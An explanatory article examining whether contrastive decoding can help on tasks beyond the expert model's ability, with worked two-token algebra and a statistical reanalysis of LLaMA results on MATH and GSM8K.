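# Contrastive decoding on tasks beyond the expert model's ability: the amplification argument and its limits

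## What is contrastive decoding, and what limit was claimed for it?

Contrastive decoding is a method for choosing the words of a language model's output with the help of a second, weaker model. At every step both models score every possible next word, and the method favours words that the stronger model, the expert, rates much more highly than the weaker one, the amateur. Neither model needs any further training. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed the method as a way to make machine-written stories and articles less repetitive. A year later O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to problems that call for reasoning. (Mike Lewis is an author of both papers.)

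Contrastive decoding raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by several percentage points, but it brought no general gain on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. O'Brien and Lewis conjectured that the method amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur, and therefore does not help on tasks far beyond the expert's ability. If this amplification argument holds, it limits how much changing the rule that picks a model's words can improve its performance.

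### From scores to words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

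Decoding is the step where a rule uses these probabilities to choose a token. The token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides the classical rules into deterministic and random ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it can miss a better sentence that begins with a less probable word. Beam search partly fixes this by keeping several unfinished candidates at once. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A low temperature setting sharpens the distribution, and a high one flattens it. Some rules also discard the less probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p or "nucleus" sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

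Greedily decoded text tends to be dull and repetitive, and sampled text tends to drift off its subject. Drift is usually the worse fault in a reasoning problem. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, point out that a model writing token by token has no mechanism to correct its mistakes, so one bad step can spoil the rest of a solution. This is why researchers who want a single answer mostly decode greedily.

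They also have the model write out its working first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps", and they obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Each step, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. The effect can be large. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give its final answer directly, with no steps before it, its accuracy on grade-school problems was 5.2%, against 20.6% with the steps. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

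### Subtracting the weaker model

The starting point for Li and colleagues was an observation about faults. Large models repeat themselves, lose the thread and contradict themselves, and small models do all of this more. When both models give their highest probability to a repetitive token, the larger one often leaves a fair amount of probability for better continuations. The small model's preferences can therefore serve as a rough map of what to avoid. In their notation each candidate token gets the score

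log (expert probability) − log (amateur probability),

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. A high score means that the expert finds the token much likelier than the amateur does.

In their example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The expert assigns these names high probability again, so greedy decoding keeps repeating them, while random sampling may pick "Washington", which makes no sense there. The correct continuation, "1961", has an expert probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding strongly favours it. The other probabilities used here are invented for illustration. If the expert gives "Hawaii" 0.5, and the amateur gives "Hawaii" 0.6 and "1961" 0.01, then the ratio of expert to amateur probability is 0.83 for "Hawaii" (logarithm −0.18) and 10 for "1961" (logarithm 2.3), so "1961" scores higher.

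On its own, though, this score is a very poor guide to which token should come next. Small models get a lot right, including most grammar, and the score is near zero whenever the two models agree. In Li and colleagues' example, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so this obviously correct token scores 0.0006, lower than many bad ones. A bad token can also score too high, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In the Hawaii text, the string "NetMessage" has an expert probability of 3 in a billion and an amateur probability of 8 in 100 trillion, so it scores 10.6, the highest of all.

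A plausibility mask deals with both failures. It drops every token whose expert probability is below a fraction, alpha, of the top token's, and the contrast then ranks only the tokens that remain. Li and colleagues set alpha to 0.1 throughout. After "unic", the cutoff is 0.099 and all tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of about 0.01, so only "orn" survives. The mask also drops "NetMessage". It always keeps "1961", whose probability is at least 0.1, because the cutoff can never exceed 0.1. With GPT-2 XL as the expert, removing the mask lowered MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01. But the mask also means that contrast can only reorder the expert's plausible candidates, and can never bring in a token whose expert probability is below the cutoff.

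With the mask in place, contrastive decoding worked well for its intended purpose. The paired models were far apart in size, for instance an expert with 13 billion parameters and an amateur with 125 million from the same OPT family. A comparison of model sizes in the same paper supported this choice. On Wikipedia text with that pair, contrastive decoding scored 0.91 for diversity of wording and 0.69 for coherence with the prompt. Nucleus sampling scored 0.92 for diversity but only 0.55 for coherence, and greedy decoding scored 0.03 for diversity. Human judges also found text from contrastive decoding more coherent than sampled text in most of the comparisons.

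Li and colleagues themselves identified a limit on easier tasks. They wrote that the idea does not carry over directly to summarisation and translation, because the most probable outputs of the large and the small model are both already good. If the small model, called the amateur, lacks the relevant faults, there is nothing useful to subtract. When they used a small summarisation model as the amateur, the summaries scored worse than those from ordinary beam search.

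### The version for reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis kept the mask and rewrote the score in terms of logits. For every token that survives the mask,

score = (1 + beta) × expert logit − beta × amateur logit.

All other tokens get a score of minus infinity. The number beta is the contrast strength. Rearranging the formula gives the expert's logit plus beta times the difference between the expert's logit and the amateur's, which is perhaps the easier way to read it: start from the expert's own view and move further in the direction in which it departs from the amateur's. In terms of probabilities, the new probability of a token is proportional to

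expert probability × (expert probability / amateur probability)^beta.

When beta is zero, the second factor disappears, leaving ordinary decoding from the expert. As beta grows without limit, the ranking of tokens comes to depend only on the ratio, as in the 2022 objective. The leading (1 + beta) keeps the overall scale of the scores roughly constant as beta changes, so a user can set the sampling temperature separately. With alpha at 0.1, the mask removes any token whose expert logit is more than 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) below the highest one.

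The default contrast strength was 0.5, much weaker than in the original method. In the invented example above, "Hawaii" now scores 0.5 × 0.83^0.5, or 0.46, and "1961" scores 0.1 × 10^0.5, or 0.32, so the expert's first choice is still selected. At a strength of 1, the scores are 0.42 and 1.0, and "1961" is selected instead. Too much contrast can lower accuracy, however. On grade-school problems, the largest expert got 51.0% right with no contrast, 56.8% at a strength of 0.5, and only 44.6% at a strength of 1. The choice of alpha mattered much less, as long as beta stayed below 1.

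That expert was LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA family. The amateur had the same architecture and training data but only 1.5 billion parameters. Both had been trained only to predict text, with no further training in following instructions or solving problems. O'Brien and Lewis prompted the models with eight worked chains of thought and chose the token with the highest contrastive score at each step. They estimated that running the amateur added 3.25% to the computation, far less than generating many complete solutions and taking a vote would add.

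Contrastive decoding has since grown into a family of methods. Wang and colleagues' August 2026 survey treats it as one of three modern paradigms. The other two are guided decoding, in which an outside scorer or a search rule steers the choice of tokens, and parallel decoding, which drafts several tokens at once for speed. Some variants of contrastive decoding contrast the final layer of a single model with an earlier layer. Others, for models that read images, contrast the output for the real picture with the output for a distorted one. Work on the expert–amateur form also continues. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) speeds it up, and *LoopCD* (2026) adapts it to models that pass their text through the same layers repeatedly, using an earlier pass as the amateur.

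The survey credits the 2023 paper with showing that contrast improves reasoning, but cautions that results depend heavily on what is contrasted, that some text comes out worse than without contrast, and that the theory is thin. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that the method in effect extrapolates from the two models towards a huge hypothetical one, and that it can miss the most obvious answers as a result. Reported gains have also been questioned in at least one application. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) builds on an earlier argument that the improvements were misleading on a common test of whether vision-language models report objects that are not in a picture.

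### Two mathematics benchmarks

The 2023 conjecture rests on the difference between two sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people, with roughly 1,000 set aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many cookies each person eats. Four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set. The difficulty for a language model is reading the question correctly and then getting every step right.

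Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. One problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to each side gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. The solver then has to write 1 + i as a length and an angle, take its two square roots, read off the real parts of the solutions and multiply them, which gives (1 − √2)/2. The hard part is seeing that completing the square will help and knowing enough about complex numbers to continue, as there is little arithmetic.

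MATH problems vary in difficulty, which matters for any claim about tasks beyond a model's ability. They span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Another published sample asks only how many different pairs of marbles a boy can choose from a handful. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The language models of 2021 averaged between 3.0% and 6.9% overall, and up to 15% on the easiest level.

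Neither benchmark still separates the best models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. The testing company Vals AI has retired its version of MATH, a sample of 500 problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads the final table, *MATH 500* (2026), with 96.4%, though Vals AI notes that the problems have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. In 2023 LLaMA-65B solved about one MATH problem in ten. Whether a task is "beyond the expert's ability" therefore depends on which model is the expert.

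### The conjecture

With the 65-billion-parameter expert, contrastive decoding raised the score on GSM8K by 5.8 points but barely changed the score on MATH, which went from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis call MATH an exception to the general improvement on arithmetic reasoning. In one sentence, they conjecture that contrastive decoding "amplifies skills that the expert has learned better than the amateur" and so "cannot help on tasks that are well beyond the expert's ability".

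The sentence makes two claims. The first is that contrast enlarges the expert's advantage over the amateur. The second is that contrast cannot help at all on hard tasks. The second could be false even if the first is true. An expert that fails nine problems in ten may still handle many single steps within those problems better than the amateur does, and contrast operates on single tokens. Conversely, contrast might fail on hard problems for a different reason, such as a side effect that spoils long calculations.

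The conclusion follows from the mechanism only if, on tasks well beyond the expert, there is little or nothing that the expert has learned better than the amateur. The sentence leaves this premise unstated. O'Brien and Lewis come closer to stating it later in the paper, where they report that contrast gave no consistent gain on GSM8K once they had removed the chains of thought from the prompt. They suggest that the task, like MATH, may then be too hard for the expert and leave "too small a gap between the expert and amateur" for contrast to exploit. On this explanation, difficulty matters only insofar as it closes the gap. Li and colleagues had found a similar limit for summarisation and translation, where contrast fails because both models are good, whereas on a hard enough task it would fail because both are bad.

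O'Brien and Lewis did not test the claims in either passage. They did not compare the two models' skill on MATH problems or check whether the benefit of contrast shrinks as problems get harder for a fixed pair of models. They also did not define "well beyond", so it is unclear whether a success rate of 10% is low enough to count. One of their figure captions states the mechanism as fact, but they make the claim about hard tasks only tentatively. The mechanism is at least partly a matter of algebra, since the formula determines how far a given difference between two models can move a given choice. Only experiments on actual models can show whether any such difference remains on hard tasks.

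## When can subtracting a weaker model's scores correct a wrong choice?

Suppose the next token in a worked solution decides whether the answer is correct. Suppose also that only two tokens matter: the right one and a wrong one that the expert would choose without contrast. Simple algebra then shows exactly when contrast changes that choice, and which parts of the amplification argument need evidence from real models.

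### The margin after contrast

A model's margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the right token to its probability for the wrong rival. The margin is positive when the right token is more probable, zero when the two are equally probable, and negative when the rival is more probable. The expert's margin is m_e and the amateur's is m_a.

Contrastive decoding makes each token's probability proportional to p_e × (p_e / p_a)^beta, where p_e and p_a are the expert's and the amateur's probabilities. Divide this expression for the right token by the same expression for the wrong one, and the constant of proportionality cancels. Taking logarithms then gives

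new margin = m_e + beta × (m_e − m_a).

So the contrastive margin is the expert's margin plus beta times the result of subtracting the amateur's margin from it. *LoopCD* contains the same two-token derivation in different notation, with a weight of beta / (1 + beta) on the amateur's scores.

Greedy decoding depends only on the sign of the new margin. If m_e is negative, the choice changes to the right token only when

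m_a < m_e × (1 + beta) / beta.

At the default strength of 0.5 the multiplier is 3, so the amateur's margin must be more than three times as negative as the expert's. Because the margins are logarithms of odds, tripling the margin means cubing the odds. If the expert favours the wrong token by 2 to 1, the amateur must favour it by more than 8 to 1. If the expert's odds are 3 to 1, the amateur's must exceed 27 to 1, and at 10 to 1 they must exceed 1,000 to 1. Contrastive decoding at this strength therefore mostly corrects errors where the expert only slightly favours the wrong token.

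The plausibility mask adds a second condition. With alpha at 0.1, the right token needs at least a tenth of the top token's expert probability, whatever the value of beta. At a beta of 0.5, the mask prevents few of these two-token corrections, because a right token at the mask's threshold wins only if the amateur gives the wrong token 1,000 times the probability it gives the right one. The mask matters more as beta rises. At a beta of 1, the required ratio falls to 100.

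### Five worked cases

The probabilities below are invented. Beta is 0.5 and alpha is 0.1 throughout.

| Situation | Expert, right / wrong | Amateur, right / wrong | m_e | m_a | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur much worse | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.60 | −0.51 | −2.48 | +0.48 | Wrong choice corrected |
| Amateur slightly worse | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.31 | Still wrong |
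| Right token below the mask | 0.02 / 0.60 | any | −3.40 | any | none | Still wrong |
| Amateur surer of the right token | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.20 | +0.22 | +1.25 | −0.29 | Right choice spoiled |
| Identical models | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 | No change |

When the amateur is much worse than the expert, contrastive decoding can select the correct token even if neither model would. Here both models rank the wrong token first, so both would choose it under greedy decoding. But the expert scores the wrong token only slightly above the correct one, while the amateur's gap is much larger. Subtracting the amateur's scores therefore corrects the choice at any contrast strength above about 0.26.

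When the amateur is only slightly worse than the expert, contrast favors the right token but not enough to correct the choice. It raises that token's score relative to the wrong one by 0.20, but a correction needs 0.51, which would take a contrast strength of about 1.26. The smaller increase would still help if the decoder sampled tokens at random instead of taking the best one, because the right token's share of the two tokens' combined probability rises from 37.5% to about 42%.

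A right token with an expert probability of 0.02 falls below the cutoff of 0.06. Lowering alpha to 0.03 would admit it, but this would hardly help at a strength of 0.5. The expert gives the wrong token 30 times the probability of the right one, so the amateur would have to give it more than 27,000 times the probability for the right token to score higher. The lower cutoff would also admit other improbable tokens, including some that should be excluded.

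Contrast can also do damage when the amateur favours the right token more strongly than the expert does. For example, if both models rank the right answer first, the expert by 1.25 to 1 and the amateur by 3.5 to 1, the subtraction removes its lead because 3.5 is more than the cube of 1.25. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees. A tiny model and a large one both identify this answer, but only the large one also gives some weight to "invertebrates", a rarer and worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly. Contrast then ranks "invertebrates" first.

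*LoopCD*, where the amateur is an early pass through the model's own layers, reports an arithmetic example in which the model correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129 with greedy decoding but 1,293 with contrastive decoding. After the digit 1, the early and final passes both ranked the correct next digit, 2, first. But the early pass gave it a slightly higher probability, and after the subtraction a comma ranked first instead. A small difference in probability can come with a large difference in margin. If the expert gave the digit 0.88 and the comma 0.10, and the amateur gave them 0.99 and 0.0001, the digit's probability would differ little, but the amateur's margin would be more than four times the expert's.

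The formula contains no information about which token is right. In both the corrected case and the spoiled one, the amateur favours the expert's first choice more than three times as strongly as the expert does, so contrast switches to the expert's second choice. That is a correction only if the first choice was wrong. The method therefore depends on how actual models behave. When a small model is much surer of a token than a large one, the token needs to be a mistake more often than it is something easy that both models know.

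*LoopCD* improved the Huginn model's accuracy on GSM8K. It corrected about three wrong answers for every two right answers it made wrong (a ratio of 1.49 to 1), so the regularity held there, but not by a wide margin.

Contrast also leaves most tokens alone. The same experiment divided 58,447 generated tokens into "hard" ones, whose lead over the nearest rival had dropped by more than 1.5 logits from its peak in an earlier pass, and "easy" ones. Contrast changed the top choice at 8.78% of the hard tokens and 0.82% of the easy ones, or roughly one token in sixty overall. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* points the same way for pairs of separate models. Across 24 combinations of model pair, benchmark and contrast strength, the expert and the amateur differed by less than 1.0 in log probability on the selected token at 81.1% of positions. At a strength of 0.5, a difference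 of that size moves the token's score by less than 0.5. (This is only an indirect guide to margins, which also depend on how the two models rate the rival.)

### Why two ignorant models cannot help each other

Contrast leaves the choice unchanged when the models are identical, because their difference is zero. Two different models will have different scores, perhaps very different ones, but if neither has any information about which token is right, the difference favors the right token no more often than chance. For example, if both models are guessing among four possible answers, the expert's guess is right a quarter of the time. Contrast may well select another answer, but that one will also be right a quarter of the time.

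If the expert's probabilities carry some information about the right token, an uninformative difference between the models does harm. Suppose the expert gives its top token a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, and that these probabilities are accurate. Switching to the runner-up for reasons unrelated to the truth lowers the chance of being right from 60% to 40%. The difference must therefore carry enough information about the right token to outweigh the higher probability the expert gives its top token.

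Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, put this in terms of errors. They treat each logit as the logit of an ideal model plus an error. The expert's error has a typical size (a standard deviation) of one unit and the amateur's has a typical size of k units, with k greater than 1. After contrast the remaining error is

(1 + beta) × expert's error − beta × amateur's error.

At one idealised extreme, the amateur makes exactly the expert's errors, only k times as large, and subtraction multiplies the expert's errors by 1 − beta × (k − 1). With beta at 0.5, this halves the errors when k is 2 and cancels them when k is 3. Larger values of k overshoot, and when k is 5 the errors are back to their original size with the opposite sign. At the other extreme, the two models' errors are independent, so they cannot cancel, and their variances add. With k at 2 and beta at 0.5, the typical error then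 grows from 1 to 1.80.

Setting k to 1 in the same formula describes two equally error-prone models. Contrasting them does nothing if they share the same errors, because the difference is zero, and adds noise if their errors are independent, raising the typical error to 1.58. Real pairs of models fall somewhere between these two extremes, and Tao and colleagues' calculation does not show where. It also assumes that errors are normally distributed around zero, which may not be true of a systematic misconception.

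Image generators offer a more direct test, since many of them use the same kind of subtraction. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step, and at each step it can move away from a weaker model's prediction. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) damaged a good image model in two ways. The undamaged model scored 2.56 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Randomly disabling 5% of the model's units worsened the score to 4.98, and subtracting a copy with 10% disabled brought it back to 2.55. Adding noise to the model's input worsened the score to 3.96, and subtracting a copy with twice as much added noise brought it back to 2.56. But when one model had disabled units and the other had noisy input, the best results came from switching subtraction off.

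Karras and colleagues concluded that a weaker version of a model makes broadly the same errors in the same places, only larger, and that subtraction works by reducing these errors. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Guidance as Variance Matching*. They found that, at the strengths people use in practice, subtraction makes individual predictions less accurate even though the finished images improve. In one widely used model, it raised the error at every step, to as much as four times its usual size. They also took two models and moved each away from the other, and the images improved in both cases, which is hard to explain if one model simply has larger versions of the other's errors. They propose that an image model predicts an average of the possible pictures, so its predictions vary too little, and that subtraction restores the missing variation.

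That account does not carry over directly to a language model that decodes greedily, because choosing the top token does not average possible outputs. Still, it makes the success of subtraction in image models weaker evidence for the shared-error explanation than it seemed in 2024. The result of the experiment with mismatched damage holds whatever the right explanation is.

### What a stronger contrast gains and costs

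Raising beta lowers the multiplier (1 + beta) / beta, so contrast can correct more errors. The third column of the following table assumes an expert that prefers the wrong token by 5 to 3, as in the first worked case. The accuracies are O'Brien and Lewis's results for LLaMA-65B on GSM8K.

| Contrast strength (beta) | Multiplier | Odds for the wrong token that the amateur must exceed | GSM8K accuracy |
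|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no correction possible | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.9 to 1 | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.6 to 1 | 56.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 44.6% |

The same multiplier determines when contrast spoils a right choice. The right token loses its lead over the rival when the amateur's margin is more than the multiplier times the expert's, so lowering the multiplier also puts more right choices at risk. As beta grows without limit, the multiplier approaches 1. Contrast would then overturn any choice, right or wrong, that the amateur prefers by even a slightly larger margin than the expert does, though it could correct an error only if the right token survives the mask.

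Errors that the two models do not share also grow with beta. If the models' errors are independent and the amateur's are twice as large as the expert's, the typical error after contrast is 1.80 times the expert's own at a beta of 0.5 and 2.83 times at a beta of 1. The accuracies in the table rise and then fall below the starting point, which is consistent with contrast mostly correcting choices at first and then spoiling more of them as beta grows. But these accuracies are for whole problems, so they do not show how many individual choices contrast corrected or spoiled.

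A real vocabulary has more than two tokens, so the right token has to beat every token that survives the mask, and a strong contrast can make a third token win. If the first worked case had another wrong token with an expert probability of 0.10 and an amateur probability of 0.001, that token would clear the cutoff of 0.05. Its score would be 0.10 × 100^0.5, or 1.0, which beats the right token's 0.73 even though the expert assigns it only a third of the right token's probability. As Chang and colleagues point out, the mask reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a stricter mask would leave the decoder with very few tokens to choose from.

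### From single tokens to whole solutions

A worked solution depends on many correct choices. Suppose it takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.80, and the model never repairs a mistake. The whole solution then succeeds with probability 0.80^10, or about 10.7%. If contrastive decoding fixes one step in 25, raising the per-step probability to 0.84, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.84^10, or about 17.5%. The model therefore solves over 60% more problems.

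If one of the ten steps is impossible for the expert, the solution fails every time, with or without contrast, no matter how much the other nine steps improve. A step could be impossible because it requires an idea whose first token the mask always removes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same calculation and tests its assumptions. The researchers gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous steps, accuracy on later steps fell further. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. For the others, correcting a choice early in a solution may help more than the simple multiplication suggests,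 and spoiling one early may do more harm. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes, however, depends less on any one step.

The steps also differ in difficulty, so experts with the same low benchmark score can differ in how much contrast could help them. Nine steps that succeed 98% of the time and one that succeeds 13% of the time also give an overall success rate of about 11%. Doubling the hard step's success rate would double the number of solved problems, but if contrast left that step unchanged and lowered the easy ones to 95%, the overall rate would fall to about 8%. An expert would also score about 11% if it always solved one-ninth of the problems and faced an impossible step in each of the others, in which case contrast could correct nothing.

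In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which a small set of key tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, largely determines whether a long output is correct, while errors on the remaining tokens become rarer as context builds up. They based this model on other people's findings and made no new measurements, and much of the evidence concerns ordinary text rather than mathematics.

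*LoopCD* has more direct evidence. Applying contrast only to the hard tokens, 10.7% of the total, raised Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K from 33.2% to 35.7%. Applying it only to the easy tokens gave 34.7%, and applying it everywhere gave 36.4%. Contrast on about a tenth of the tokens was therefore enough for most of the gain, though contrast on the others also helped. In a separate test, *LoopCD* took problems that the model had solved and replaced up to five tokens with random draws from the top three candidates. Replacing hard tokens made 52.9% of the solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% for the same number of easy tokens.

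Changing a token does little good if the error lies elsewhere. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model that answers questions about recordings as the expert, and the same model without the recording as the amateur. When the expert wrongly replied that it had received no audio, the amateur gave the expert's first token an average probability of 0.66, and contrast changed that token in 91.5% of cases. Of these answers, 56.0% became right where the first token changed and 10.5% where it did not. When the expert had instead reasoned its way to a wrong answer, contrast changed the first token in 82% of cases, but answers became right about equally often with a change (23.6%) and without one (22.6%), because the error in a faulty argument is seldom in its first word.

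### What follows from the algebra, and what does not

If "learned better" means having a larger margin for the right token, then it is true by definition that contrast amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur. The new margin equals the expert's margin plus beta times its advantage over the amateur. If the expert has no such advantage at a decisive token, contrast cannot correct a wrong choice there. It also cannot produce a token that the mask has removed. Both limits hold for any pair of models and any task.

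But the subtraction also amplifies differences between the models that are unrelated to skill. An expert can be much more accurate than its amateur across a benchmark and still assign a lower probability than the amateur does to an easy, correct token. In that case, contrast weakens the expert's correct choice.

On tasks well beyond the expert's ability, its margins at the decisive tokens may be no better than the amateur's, or may be too negative for the available contrast to overcome. Whether either condition holds has to be tested empirically. Low accuracy does not imply either one, and accuracy does not appear in the formula. In the first worked case, both models choose the wrong token, so they are equally inaccurate there, but contrast still corrects the choice.

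Low accuracy helps the method in one way, because there are fewer right answers to spoil. In the three audio models that Lin and colleagues tested, 91% to 94% of the answers that were right without contrast stayed right with it. If contrast spoils 9% of a model's right answers, a model with 75% accuracy would have to correct 27% of its wrong answers to break even, while a model with 10% accuracy would have to correct only 1%. The comparison is rough, since right answers to hard problems may have smaller margins over wrong ones and be easier to spoil.

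An improvement can also be hard to see when accuracy is low. If the chance of getting each of ten steps right rises from 0.60 to 0.63, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6% to 1.0%, which is about 19 more problems solved on a test of 5,000. The proportional gain is the same as when each step's chance rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but a table rounded to whole percentages would show 1% both before and after.

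A proper test of the conjecture would find the first decisive token that the expert got wrong in each failed solution, and record both models' probabilities for the right token and the wrong one. O'Brien and Lewis report accuracies for whole benchmarks, which don't distinguish failures where the right token came a close second from failures where it was never among the candidates.

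## What did the experiment on the MATH benchmark show?

O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters as experts on MATH. They paired each with the usual 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and used the default contrast strength of 0.5. Contrastive decoding slightly lowered the scores of three experts, including the largest, and raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter model from 6.9% to 8.1%.

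They also ran these models on four other sets of word problems. ASDiv and SVAMP contain mostly short problems. In an ASDiv problem that Wei and colleagues reproduce, Ellen has six more balls than Marin, who has nine, and the question is how many Ellen has. AQuA contains algebra problems with five answer options, so guessing scores about 20%. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with contrastive decoding.

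| Expert | MATH | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.0 → 2.9 | 10.7 → 14.3 | 27.3 → 31.5 | 40.2 → 39.7 | 21.0 → 19.0 |
| 13B | 4.2 → 3.8 | 17.4 → 22.7 | 39.4 → 43.1 | 49.0 → 52.0 | 18.1 → 16.0 |
| 30B | 6.9 → 8.1 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 60.1 → 62.5 | 23.8 → 29.8 |
| 65B | 10.6 → 10.3 | 51.0 → 56.8 | 69.1 → 67.8 | 67.2 → 71.9 | 33.3 → 36.9 |

On GSM8K, all four experts gained, by 5.6 points on average. On MATH, the average change was 0.1 points. Three of the four experts gained on SVAMP and three on ASDiv, though not the same three. The two smaller experts' AQuA scores are about what guessing would give, so the changes in those scores mean nothing.

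### How much of this could be chance?

A model's score on a test depends partly on chance. If the model has probability p of solving each problem and the test has n problems, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

O'Brien and Lewis do not state how many MATH problems they used. The official test set has 5,000. They cannot have used the 500-problem sample that many later papers use, because each problem in it is worth 0.2 points and a score such as 2.9% or 8.1% could not occur. With 5,000 problems, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The next table assumes 5,000 problems and treats the runs with and without contrast as independent.

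| Expert | Problems solved, without → with contrast | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 150 → 145 | −0.1 | 0.34 | −0.3 |
| 13B | 210 → 190 | −0.4 | 0.39 | −1.0 |
| 30B | 345 → 405 | +1.2 | 0.53 | +2.3 |
| 65B | 530 → 515 | −0.3 | 0.61 | −0.5 |

None of the three losses differs reliably from zero. In *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the experts, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report MATH scores of 2.9%, 3.9%, 7.1% and 10.6% for the same four models without contrast. Those scores differ from O'Brien and Lewis's starting scores by up to 0.3 points. So for three of the four experts, contrast changed the score about as much as running the same model in a different laboratory's set-up did.

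The gain of the 30-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss. Both runs used the same problems, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing such runs question by question, because luck in the choice of questions affects both alike. O'Brien and Lewis published only totals, so nobody else can make that comparison. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the gain is a little over three standard errors.

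The totals alone also set a lower limit on the gain in standard errors. In the least favourable case, the 405 problems solved with contrast would include none of the 345 that the expert solved without it, and the gain would still be 2.2 standard errors. If they included half of the 345, which is more plausible, the gain would be 3.0 standard errors.

With four experts there were four chances for a fluke. If contrast had no effect at all, the chance that at least one of four independent changes would reach 2.3 standard errors in either direction is about 9%. For three standard errors it is about 1%. The gain is therefore probably real, provided that O'Brien and Lewis did use the full test set. (With 1,000 problems it would be only one standard error when the runs are treated as independent.)

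These results fit the conjecture poorly. Judged by accuracy, MATH was further beyond the 30-billion-parameter expert than beyond the largest one, yet the weaker expert gained and the stronger one did not. A defender can answer that a task is not "well beyond" the ability of a model that solves 6.9% of it. But then MATH was not well beyond the largest expert either, since it solved 10.6%, and the conjecture no longer explains why that expert failed to gain.

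### Was the test able to detect a gain?

The GSM8K results give some idea of how large a gain to expect at such low accuracy. There, contrastive decoding multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.39 for each of the three smaller experts and by 1.26 for the largest. Getting the same factor for all three smaller experts is a little surprising, since their starting scores ranged from 10.7% to 35.3%.

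If contrastive decoding had changed the odds of a correct answer on MATH by the same factors as on GSM8K, the four experts would have scored 4.1%, 5.8%, 9.3% and 13.0%. They scored 2.9%, 3.8%, 8.1% and 10.3%. The test was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, since even for the smallest expert, a rise from 3.0% to 4.1% would have been about three standard errors. Three experts gained nothing close to the predicted benefit, and the remaining one gained about half of it.

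A much smaller benefit could still have gone unnoticed. For the largest expert, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.5 to +0.9 points.

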